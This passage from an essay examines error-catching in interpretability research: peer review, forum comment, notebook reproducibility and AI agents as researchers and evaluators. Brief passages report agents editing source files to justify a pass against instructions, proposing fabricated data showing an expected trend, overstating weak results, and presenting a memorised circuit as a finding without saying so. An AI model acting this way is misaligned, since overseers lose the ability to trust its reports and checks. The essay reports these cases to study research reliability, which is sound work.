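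Researchers could test the copying claim after a popular course changes an exercise. If ARENA replaced mean ablation with resample ablation, for example, they could check whether later students' projects made the same switch, and then rerun some of those projects with both types of ablation. No published study appears to have done this.

Researchers can check their own results by repeating them with other settings, but the computing time this takes varies widely. Trying a second kind of ablation on a few heads in GPT-2 small takes minutes. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours on a graphics processor to find 75 circuits, or almost ten hours each. At that rate, the 100 repeated searches that *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends would take about 41 days on one processor. A student with a free Colab account could realistically repeat a search only with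 a much faster approximation such as EAP-IG, which makes the results noisier.

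## How well open comment and peer review catch errors

A student who can't repeat a circuit search has to rely on other people to notice errors in the published result. Conference reviewers may catch them before publication and readers may catch them afterwards, but both groups have been especially slow to notice when a plausible conclusion fits the evidence no better than another conclusion would.

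### Two explanations of one small network

The clearest example among reviewed papers involves the very simple task of combining rearrangements of five cards. Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call such a system a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements and output the result. They released their code with a demo notebook, and the paper passed review at ICML.

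They explained the network with representation theory, which assigns a matrix (a grid of numbers) to each rearrangement. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement, so a network could solve the task by looking up matrices and multiplying them. The evidence looked strong, since patterns predicted from just two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing the parts of the network that counted as noise under the theory didn't harm its predictions and often improved them.

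In December 2023, Stander, Yu and colleagues reported a different algorithm in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They recreated the same setup, training 128 networks on rearrangements of five cards and 100 on rearrangements of six. In their account, neurons sort the rearrangements into cosets, sets such as "everything that moves the card in place 1 to place 5".

A simplified version of one of their neurons assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the card from place 1 to place 2, which has the number 2. The second moves the card in place 4, which has the number −2, to place 5. The neuron subtracts the second number from the first and gets 2 − (−2) = 4. The result isn't zero, so the two places differ, and the card that started in place 1 doesn't end up in place 5. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final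 places, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

More than 99.2% of the neurons grouped rearrangements by coset at least partly. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks looked up or multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Their paper also passed review at ICML, a year after the first.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found a structure that both teams had overlooked. Four cards, for example, can be placed at the corners of a tetrahedron. Every rearrangement of the cards moves the corners onto one another, and a matrix describes the movement. Each neuron in effect measures how far one corner ends up along a fixed direction. The measurements come from a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had claimed. Because a corner can end up in only four positions,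 the rearrangements also fall into four cosets, as Stander and colleagues had claimed. The same holds for five cards in four dimensions.

The new account also explained why networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size, which had been a puzzle. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues calculated that the more common set needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100.

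The researchers tested each explanation by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Over 100 networks, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4% with the new explanation and 0% with the coset explanation. A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation, because the program's bound may have been too conservative. Even with the new explanation, the program guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and the researchers claim to understand only the other half.

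Later theorists have accepted the reconciliation. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes the two accounts as unified. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that each neuron in a similar network settles on a single irreducible representation, a set of matrices that can't be broken down into smaller ones. Their proof is easier because their network squares its inputs instead of replacing negative values with zero, as the earlier networks did.

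### Why reviewers couldn't have settled it

Most of what the first two teams reported about their networks was true. Stander and colleagues concluded that most of the original evidence fitted their coset explanation equally well. A reviewer who checked every claim in the first paper against its figures would therefore have found little to object to, and the coset explanation didn't exist yet. The paper didn't explain how the network multiplied its matrices. A careful reviewer could have asked about that step, but only new experiments could have answered the question.

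The second paper had a similar weakness. Stander and colleagues tested their coset explanation by changing the networks, for example by swapping the numbers for the first and second rearrangements, and the networks responded as predicted. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then repeated the tests on a network that the coset explanation can't describe and got broadly similar results. Passing the tests is therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, although failing them could have shown it was wrong.

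Stander and colleagues found the problem after retraining the networks, and they had help from the first team. They thank Chughtai for discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". Informal contact and formal publication worked together in this case, so it is hard to credit either one alone.

### Two committees for the same papers

Conference organisers have tested whether reviewers agree, which is easier than testing whether they are right. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23.0% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review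 Process Become More Arbitrary*).

The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of these papers on average. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree on

*2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) = 35.1%*

of them. The real committees therefore did better than chance, but each still rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates from public scores that two committees at ICLR would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. Huang's model slightly overstated agreement when tested against the 2021 experiment.

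These figures don't measure how many errors reviewers miss. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that picked papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. They also estimate that, after adjusting for how harsh each reviewer is, about half of the variation in scores comes from personal opinion. Two reviewers can disagree about whether a circuit is interesting without either missing an error.

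The 2021 experiment gives some evidence of errors that reviewers missed. The organisers asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers to explain the disagreement, and in 48% of responses they described the paper as borderline. In some other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had overlooked. The conference judged that four papers accepted by one committee had a fatal flaw, and eventually rejected them.

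### Errors that survive review

Researchers can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting mistakes in papers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on academic publishing, describes a medical study in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the journal BMJ. Individual reviewers found an average of about 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine. If three reviewers each found a third of the errors independently, together they would find about 70%. Real reviewers probably do worse, because they tend to notice the same obvious mistakes.

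Published AI papers also contain many errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in 2,500 papers from three peer-reviewed venues. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. Most were minor, but 23.8% of the ICLR papers had at least one that might affect how readers interpret or reproduce the work. The researchers reviewed 316 flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263 (83.2%). The checker found only 60% of 90 errors they had planted, so the true number per paper may be higher.

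There seems to be no comparable figure for forum posts or notebooks, so this can't show whether reviewed papers are more or less accurate. Bianchi and colleagues also told the checker to ignore experimental design, so it would not have caught the dispute about card rearrangements or the missing comparisons that caused trouble for sparse autoencoders.

### Reviews that readers can see

Distill combined peer review with open comment. Its editors ran reviews on GitHub and made them public when the article came out. Readers could also raise problems after publication. If an author ignored a significant problem, the editors could display it in the article's margin without the author's agreement. People who download a conference paper as a PDF usually get no such warning.

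Open comment seems to have worked best for small corrections. Distill (2018) reported that readers had fixed typos, made more thorough edits and started discussions with authors, but gave no example of a reader overturning a result. Few readers tried the code. More than 6,000 people had opened the notebooks that came with some articles, but that was only about 3% of the people who viewed those articles.

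Some articles in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, including one from 2022 on how small models store more features than they have neurons, end with comments and replications by outside researchers. Readers can therefore see that somebody else got the same result. However, the authors invite the commenters, and a colleague who agrees to replicate an experiment before publication may be better placed to find a bug than to question whether the experiment matters.

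### The rise of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a bigger test of both systems, because researchers published work on them in forums and at conferences at the same time. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum about using sparse autoencoders to separate features that a network stores on top of one another. In autumn 2023, Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to language models in a preprint, and Anthropic did so in a web article. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, credit the two 2023 works with starting the boom that followed.

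Over the next year, researchers looked for better ways to train the autoencoders and released large collections of them, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. They mostly judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructed a model's activations from a few features. Reconstruction accuracy is easy to measure, but an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the concepts the model uses. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only three earlier studies in which autoencoders had helped with a practical task, and two in which they hadn't.

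Peer review didn't change this either. Most of the field continued to rely on reconstruction after Cunningham and colleagues' paper passed review at ICLR in 2024.

### The comparisons of 2025

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether sparse autoencoders could steer two Gemma 2 models towards a given concept. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The researchers combined the three scores with a harmonic mean:

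*score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)*

The harmonic mean of scores of 2, 2 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge regardless of the question would therefore score zero, even if it looks impressive in a demonstration.

Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which means training the model further. *AxBench* also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. One of the best detectors was the difference in means, which needs only two averages:

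*direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it*

The researchers calculated it from 144 labelled examples per concept. Sparse autoencoders were "not competitive" at either task.

A month later, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoders help with probing, using 113 datasets. One task was to tell whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. Some probes used the model's activations directly, while others used only the autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. The researchers thought the features might help most when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from the training data.

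To avoid giving the new method an unfair advantage, they chose the best probe for each dataset on separate validation data and then tested only that one, rather than trying dozens of autoencoders and reporting whichever did best on the test data. They did this once with only ordinary probes to choose from and once with autoencoder probes added.

Adding another probe to choose from can lower the test score. For example, if an ordinary probe scored 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an autoencoder probe scored 0.91 and 0.88, a researcher choosing by validation score would pick the autoencoder probe and lose 0.01 on the test data. In practice, with plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding it as an option slightly lowered the average test score. It gave no consistent advantage in the harder conditions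 either. The autoencoders had also seemed useful for finding faulty datasets, but simpler methods found similar problems.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported further negative results in a post on the Alignment Forum. Autoencoder probes had done worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, and the team said it would give the method lower priority. Nanda co-wrote both this post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. Some of the people who had done most to develop and teach the method therefore helped to show its limits, and by posting on a forum they could announce their change of plan without waiting for a conference.

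### Whether the correction came late

Some critics on the forums called the failure unsurprising and asked why nobody had pointed it out sooner. Fifteen months passed between Anthropic's 2023 article and *AxBench*. The release date of Gemma Scope helps explain the delay, since both large comparisons relied on it and it came out only in mid-2024. Before then, an academic team would have had to train its own autoencoders on a model large enough to be worth steering.

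That explains part of the delay. But the difference in means and ordinary probes were old methods that took little compute, and language researchers had been warning about missing baselines since at least 2019. Someone could have run a smaller comparison in 2023 on the autoencoders that already existed. Anyone who read the papers could see that the baselines were missing, so this was a worse failure than the dispute over card rearrangements. Neither reviewers nor commenters pressed the point hard enough.

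The correction may have gone too far. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* relied on poor descriptions of what each feature represents. A language model writes these descriptions automatically, and if it labels a feature "baseball" when the feature responds to scores of any kind, the wrong label is enough to make steering fail. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With the new labels, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, although prompting was still better.

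This only partly rescues sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen removed features that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept at most the 50 best matches between features and tags, so a user who wants a particular concept may find no suitable feature. Their approach also needs labelled data, and one attraction of sparse autoencoders was that they find features without it. In 2026 the case for using sparse autoencoders to detect or steer towards a concept that a researcher can already name and label is weak. The comparisons are much weaker evidence about their use for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, and Kantamneni and colleagues explicitly allow that they may have other uses.

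### Which corrections reached users

The best-documented corrections took between nine months and two and a half years to appear:

| Original work | Who corrected it | Time taken | What users find now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, a forum post | Its author, then Belrose and colleagues | 9 months, then 31 months | An improved lens, but some newer tools offer only the original |
| Nanda's credit for activation patching, in a guide and a notebook | Saphra and Wiegreffe | About 2 years | The old credit was still in the notebook in January 2026 |
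| Matrix explanation of card rearrangements, a reviewed paper | Stander and colleagues, then Wu, Jaburi and colleagues | 10 months, then 20 months | Two later papers that readers have to find for themselves |
| Sparse autoencoders in language models, a web article and a reviewed paper | *AxBench*, then Kantamneni and colleagues | 15 to 16 months | Public code for the comparisons |

In all of these cases, publishing the correction was easier than getting it to the people who used the original. An author can edit a post or notebook in a minute, but only the original page changes. A student who saved a notebook to their own Colab account keeps the old version, and a fork (a separate copy of a code project on GitHub) stays as it was until its owner brings in the changes. Code pasted into another project has no link to its source.

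Some corrections are also hard to find. ARENA asks students to report mistakes in its Slack group, which helps the maintainers but does little for someone who downloaded the exercises last year. No published study seems to have checked how many copies of a notebook changed after the original was corrected, though this would be fairly easy to do for public code. For example, Nanda's IOI notebook names the wrong head in one passage. After he fixes it, a researcher could search GitHub for copies that still contain the original sentence.

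### Reviewed posts and continuous review

ICLR has tried to combine the two systems since 2022 with a track for blog posts. Authors explain or criticise published research in an informal style, reviewers assess the posts, and the conference publishes the accepted ones. This gives academic credit for work that conferences otherwise seldom reward, such as explaining why a known result doesn't hold up. It can't help much with speed, because posts have to wait for the yearly deadline.

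In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that review should continue after publication. They say that replications, failed experiments and criticisms often end up in Discord messages, social media threads and private correspondence, where most users of a method will never see them. They propose a shared platform for this material, guidelines that the community would revise as it learned more, and a record of which claims depend on which others. The record might be the most useful part, since it would show which claims to recheck when a result fails.

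The proposal for a comment platform opens with the dispute over card rearrangements, which doesn't support it very well. The proposal attributes the dispute to inconsistent methods, but Stander and colleagues had copied the original setup closely and differed mainly in what they looked for in the weights. The two teams were also already in touch. Better-organised comments wouldn't have saved much time, because nobody had yet had the idea needed to resolve the dispute. The platform would probably have helped more with sparse autoencoders, where one page listing every practical test would have made it obvious how few there were.

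Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform needs active users to be worthwhile. Distill's volunteer editors burned out, which suggests that active participation may be hard to sustain.

### A fair comparison

The table includes only errors that somebody eventually found, so it can't show how many errors each system misses. To measure that, researchers would need to plant errors themselves. They could add them to a set of interpretability write-ups and assign each write-up at random to conference-style reviewers or to a forum whose members had agreed to take part. Posting false results on a public forum without warning would be a bad idea, since somebody might use them.

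Tests of how well review catches errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. In each of the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. People may also have trouble noticing omissions, such as a missing baseline.

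Litvak didn't count false alarms, but a fair trial would have to, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error. It would also need to record how many hours people spent reviewing. A conference assigns three or four reviewers to every paper, whereas a popular post might attract fifty readers and a dull one none. An average over all posts could therefore hide that most got no scrutiny.

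Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If reviewers found 30% of the planted errors and commenters found 45%, the difference would barely be statistically significant with 90 errors in each group. The researchers would then have to correct the write-ups and wait several months to see who was still using the old versions.

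## Checking research by running its code

Conference reviewers and forum readers mostly judge a study by its write-up. Reviewers often lack the time to run the code, and few of Distill's readers opened its notebooks. A third position in the debate over informal publishing is therefore that the venue matters less than whether somebody reruns the work and records what they find. Two papers from 2026 develop this idea. Lan and colleagues propose a public record of such checks, and *The Story is Not the Science*, by Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, tests whether an AI system can carry them out. Mechanistic interpretability suits both projects because its claims are usually about specific parts of a model, and anyone with the same model can intervene on those parts again.

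### What a saved notebook leaves out

Rerunning a saved notebook may not reproduce its output. Users can run cells in any order and as often as they like, and the notebook saves only the text, the code and each cell's latest output, not the state of the program that produced the output.

Suppose one notebook cell calculates a patching effect of 5.6, and the next divides it by the full gap of 7.0 and stores the result under the same name. Running both cells once gives the correct score of 0.8. If the researcher runs the second cell again, it divides 0.8 by 7.0 and prints 0.11. The saved notebook then has correct code above a wrong number, and anyone who runs it from top to bottom will get 0.8. Programmers call this hidden state. A researcher can cause a similar problem by deleting a cell that later cells still need, because the program keeps the deleted cell's variables in memory until it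 restarts.

Software versions can also cause problems. A notebook that installs TransformerLens without specifying a version gets the newest version on the day it runs, along with that version's default settings. A container avoids this by packaging code with the exact software it needs. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) describes a system that builds containers automatically, partly from the lines in which a notebook imports its libraries. Those lines normally name a library but not its version, so they can't show which version the researcher used.

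### How often public notebooks still run

*A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.4 million notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. The team tried to run the 863,878 Python notebooks that had a known Python version and execution order. Only 24% ran without errors, according to *CRABS* (2025), and about 4% gave the original results. The most common causes of failure, quoted in *1.4 Million Jupyter Notebooks* (2021), were missing packages, hidden state, cells run out of order, and data that the team couldn't get. When the team later tried other cell orders, the share that reproduced their results rose from 4.90% to 15.04%, according to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025). Many of the results could therefore be recovered, but a reader would have had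 to guess the order.

Notebooks behind published papers don't seem to do much better. *Fine-grained exploration of the reproducibility of research-related Jupyter notebooks at scale* (deRSE25, 2025) describes a study of 27,271 notebooks associated with 3,467 biomedical publications. Only 1,203 ran to the end in an automatic test, and 324 of those gave different results from the originals. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) tested 19 notebooks by hand and fully reproduced two. Fifteen failed, 11 of them because data files were missing, and the outcome for the other two was unclear.

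Many failures are superficial. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) found that 34,659 of 42,546 popular notebooks (81%) didn't run, but classed only 21.3% as beyond repair. The researchers had a language model write artificial input data for notebooks whose files were missing, and such methods fully restored 5.4% of the broken notebooks. Running a notebook on artificial data can show that the code works, but can't confirm the original result. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026) uses a better standard. It accepts a repair only if the notebook runs to the end and gets close to its originally reported score.

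Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on interpretability notebooks. Missing data may be less of a problem for them, because the prompts are often in the code and the models are free to download. But they depend on libraries that change quickly, and their code works only if particular activations have particular shapes.

A successful rerun doesn't show that a result is correct, because the code may repeat the same mistake every time, but rerunning the code can make the mistake easier to find. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) mentions an epidemiology paper whose notebook let other researchers repeat the analysis, which led to the paper's retraction. Rewriting an experiment from scratch is a stricter test than rerunning the original code. Miller and colleagues did this for their study of circuit faithfulness, so they had to understand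 each choice the original researchers had made.

### An AI evaluator that runs the code

Bai and colleagues tested their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, on 30 research projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a known result, such as the IOI circuit. In another ten, an agent had investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were human researchers' code repositories, including the one for ROME.

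MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and answers pass-or-fail questions about a study's coherence, reproducibility and generalisability. For coherence, it checks whether the conclusions match the results and whether the researcher justified the main choices. It also checks whether the code runs and gives the same answers again, and whether a finding holds for at least one new model or example. To check reproducibility, one agent repeats the experiment without seeing the final report, so it can't copy the reported numbers. A second agent then compares the new results with the old ones and allows a difference of up to 5%.

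Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Human judges who answered the same questions found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the judges did not.

One of the extra failures was in a replication about how GPT-2 completes acronyms. The research agent had reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, using only the first 20 examples without saying so, but the evaluator got 0.72. The human judge found nothing wrong. In the IOI replication, the research agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the circuit, although the circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's, so the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. Among the human-written repositories, one lacked the code for two sets of experiments reported in its paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open because of a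 missing bracket.

The judges noticed some errors that the evaluator missed. For example, a report on multilingual instructions gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 for the whole task, but the number came from a single translation task.

The overlap between the two gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. The evaluator reported 67 + 51 = 118 failures. If it and the judges had searched independently, the expected total would be

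*87 × 118 / 67 = 153*

which is 15 more than the 138 they found between them. They used the same questions, so they probably had some of the same blind spots, which makes 153 too low. False alarms among the extra 51 would make it too high.

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of the evaluator. One could read only the final report, and the other could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the judges fell from above 80% to about 45% on average. The restricted versions tended to fail work that the judges had passed, rather than overlook more errors. This is good evidence that an AI evaluator needs to run the code. It is weaker evidence about human reviewers, because the study had no group of people who read only the papers.

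### What the failure rates mean

A project can be among the 90% that failed without having reached a false conclusion. One reproducibility check is whether a block of code unnecessarily repeats another, and the judges and the evaluator agreed on this only 30–40% of the time. A project can also fail because one block crashed, even if the research agent fixed the problem in the next block.

The scoring rule also raised the failure rate. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator three times and passed a project on a given check only if all three runs passed it. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a good project, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one wrong failure is then

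*1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%*

If two of the three runs had to agree, the chance would be only 2.8%. When Bai and colleagues tried this majority rule, agreement with the judges rose to 89.4%.

The human standard is fairly weak as well. The judges were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them judged each project, so we can't tell how often two judges would have agreed. They also rated the quality of the evaluator's assessments at more than 4.7 out of 5 on average, though outside experts might have given lower scores.

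The paper doesn't separate the 90% figure or the 51 extra failures into human and agent work, but it does so for some other results:

| | Agent replications | Agent work on open questions | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Passed the check for statistical uncertainty | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Agreement between evaluator and judge | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
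| Average time per human judgement | 1.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

The clearest difference is that six of the ten human projects adequately reported error bars or statistical tests, while none of the agents' projects did. The overall pass rates are close but not quite comparable, because the evaluator didn't check whether human researchers had followed instructions. All the failures to generalise were in human repositories, which Bai and colleagues attribute partly to demonstration code written for one type of model.

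MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes to check an agent's project and about an hour to check a human repository, but it still needed supervision. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, against its instructions, and the team had to restrict its access to them. It also sometimes ran selected functions when it should have run the exact code.

### Coding agents as readers of tutorials

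Besides checking research, coding agents now use interpretability documentation. Developers write files called skills, which explain to an agent when and how to use a tool. One such file for TransformerLens contains recipes for activation patching, the IOI circuit and induction heads. Users can install it from a public collection, and Smithery, another online index of skills, carries largely the same text.

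People who copy the recipes pick up some good habits, such as using the logit difference and choosing sentences that differ as little as possible, but they also copy mistakes. To find induction heads, the code gives GPT-2 small the sequence A B A, where A and B are arbitrary tokens, and measures how strongly each head attends from the second A to B. An induction head should do this because B came after A the first time. But B is also the token just before the second A, so a head that always attends to the previous token will score just as well. The sequence A B C D A would distinguish the two, because an induction head would attend to B and a previous-token head to D.

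The IOI recipe ranks heads by their direct contribution to the logit difference on a single sentence. A comment in the code suggests that this will identify the backup name movers, but the ranking can miss some of them because they do little until a researcher ablates the main name movers. The patching recipe replaces activations position by position without checking that both sentences have the same number of tokens. If the corrupted sentence is longer, the code can run without an error and patch the wrong words.

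The file is also out of date. It describes version 3 of TransformerLens as an early test release and uses the old loader with its default settings. Correcting the original wouldn't update the copies already on people's computers, as with a copied notebook. An agent could apply the induction test to dozens of models before anyone looked at the results, whereas a student who copies it might apply it to one.

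Agents also have their own defaults. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to have a team of AI agents produce a machine learning paper from start to finish. Three failed, and one produced a paper that passed review at an experimental venue for AI-written research. The first of the six recurring problems they list is a bias towards defaults from the training data. A correct instruction file may therefore not be enough if the agent saw a different setting many times in training.

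### Research agents inside notebooks

Many of the features that make notebooks convenient for people also help agents. *You and Your Research Agent*, an October 2025 article by the interpretability company Goodfire, calls direct access to a live notebook the biggest lesson from several months of using research agents. The agent can load a large model once, and if a later step fails, it can fix and rerun that cell without starting again. People can check the code and results in a single file. Goodfire released its notebook tool, and Bai and colleagues used it for both their research agent and their evaluator.

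Other developers have built similar tools. Seer, a library for interpretability experiments by agents, can give an agent full access to a notebook and includes documentation for language models. The notebook company marimo offers a tool that lets coding agents run code in a live notebook, and a skill with instructions for using it. An agent can create hidden state just as a person can, so it would be sensible to restart the notebook and run it from top to bottom before trusting the result.

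Goodfire found that its agents were too optimistic. One that couldn't download a dataset proposed making up data that showed the expected trend. Agents also described weak results as a "meaningful signal" and accepted 100% accuracy that was caused by a bug. Goodfire partly blamed the lack of any automatic test for a research conclusion. It had a second model criticise the first one's work, and in one case GPT-5 found an error in code by Claude Sonnet 4. Even so, human checking remained the main bottleneck. These were 2025 models, and Goodfire expected many of the problems to fade as models improved.

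### When an agent already knows the answer

Reproducing a well-known result is a poor test of whether an agent can do research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes a system based on Claude Opus 4.1 that tried to work out what the parts of six known circuits do. It could design its own experiments and use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, all implemented with TransformerLens. It used these tools 6,382 times across all its runs, but did about as well as a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go.

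When the researchers asked Claude directly, it could list the IOI circuit's heads and their functions from memory. During the analysis, it hadn't mentioned recognising the task, and it had mostly explained its findings without using the original paper's terms. Anyone reading only its research log could easily have mistaken its answer for a new discovery.

To find out whether the system was using its experiments at all, the researchers mixed the real results with shuffled ones:

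*noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result*

Claude's accuracy fell substantially once α rose above 0.7. Noise should have made little difference if Claude were simply reciting the answer, so memory can't explain everything. Accuracy hardly changed below 0.7, which is harder to interpret. If the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and shuffling moves that probability to an unrelated word, then at α = 0.6 "Mary" still has about 0.32 and the unrelated word has 0.48. Over several sentences, the right name would keep appearing near the top while the unrelated word changed. Claude may have found this pattern by reading the data carefully, or it may have relied on memory.

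The agent's disagreements with published work were sometimes useful. An earlier paper had labelled one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. The researchers then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent by its agreement with the earlier paper would have counted the agent's result as a mistake.

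The researchers therefore suggest a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers scored how interchangeable the heads in each group were, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across five tasks, the human experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups scored higher than random groups on every task, but usually lower than the experts'. The test can't show whether the agent described a group's job correctly.

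Memorisation also makes agreement between agents less informative. Goodfire treats several agents reaching the same conclusion as a form of replication. But agents based on the same model have learned the same published results and many of the same habits, so agreement among five of them about IOI is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent research teams. Agreement about a new task or an unfamiliar model would be stronger evidence.

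An agent asked to confirm a famous circuit can reach the published conclusion by remembering it. Agents are therefore most useful for checks that don't depend on knowing the right answer, such as whether the code runs, whether a table matches its data and whether a result survives a different random seed. Evidence from social science suggests that they can do some of this alone. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues report that AI reproduced results from social science papers without human help 37% of the time. They conclude that unsupervised AI could be valuable where human review would cost too much, but they found no immediate advantage when people supervised the work.

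### Keeping a record of what people find

If someone reruns a study and tells only a few colleagues what happened, everyone else has to repeat the work. To prevent this, Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform, community guidelines and a record of the evidence for each claim.

Researchers would use the proposed platform to review work continuously, posting anything from full replications to comments on a single plot, and would get credit through their public profiles. Lan and colleagues cite a comment on the IOI team's LessWrong post. The commenter had tested the circuit with another method, which recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, and was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone may have answered the question since, but a newcomer has no easy way to find out.

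The guidelines would come from these results. For instance, if several replications failed because the original researchers had used only one set of prompts, a user could propose a guideline to test more than one. Each proposed guideline would have its own page, where people could argue about it and link to experiments. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal.

The record of evidence would point to a particular plot, experiment or assumption, whereas a citation usually points to a whole paper. If the label on the Pythia head turned out to be wrong, the software could alert everyone following a claim that relied on it. AI agents could trace the links, and people would check the agents' work.

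Lan and colleagues justify the proposal by arguing that hospitals and banks can't rely on interpretability findings they have no way to judge, and that researchers have little incentive to check old work when new papers bring more prestige. They also cite precedents in other fields, such as biology's minimum standards for reporting gene-expression experiments.

The guidelines come with a warning against treating them as "definitive checklists of correctness", because a study can pass every check and still be wrong in a way that nobody thought to test. In a hypothetical example given with the warning, researchers use activation patching to explain how a model detects heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The auditors find the data and prompts satisfactory and reproduce the main plots, but then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they switch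 to the logit difference, several parts of the model that had seemed important turn out to have no effect or a negative one, so an audit that stopped after the successful rerun would have approved a false conclusion.

Bai and colleagues' experience supports the warning. They used a fixed checklist so they could compare the evaluator with human judges, but noticed informally that the evaluator could find more problems without one.

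Some people may object that the field is too young for standards, or that standards would discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that the research will be harder to organise later, and that general methods such as activation patching will probably last. This is persuasive for simple requirements such as recording software versions, but less so for rules about which ablation to use, since the right choice depends on the question. In any case, Lan and colleagues hadn't yet recruited any users for the platform.

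Organised replication can start on a smaller scale. Second Look Research, which Lan and colleagues mention, aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and other AI safety research. It has run a summer fellowship to produce them, and found that writing up the results can take longer than the engineering.

The LessWrong user zroe1 estimated in *zroe1's Shortform* that a junior researcher could check how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year. At 25 hours each, a hundred papers would take 2,500 hours, or a little over a year's work for one person. One supportive commenter worried that replicators might mistake a missing detail for a false result, and advised contacting the original researchers first.

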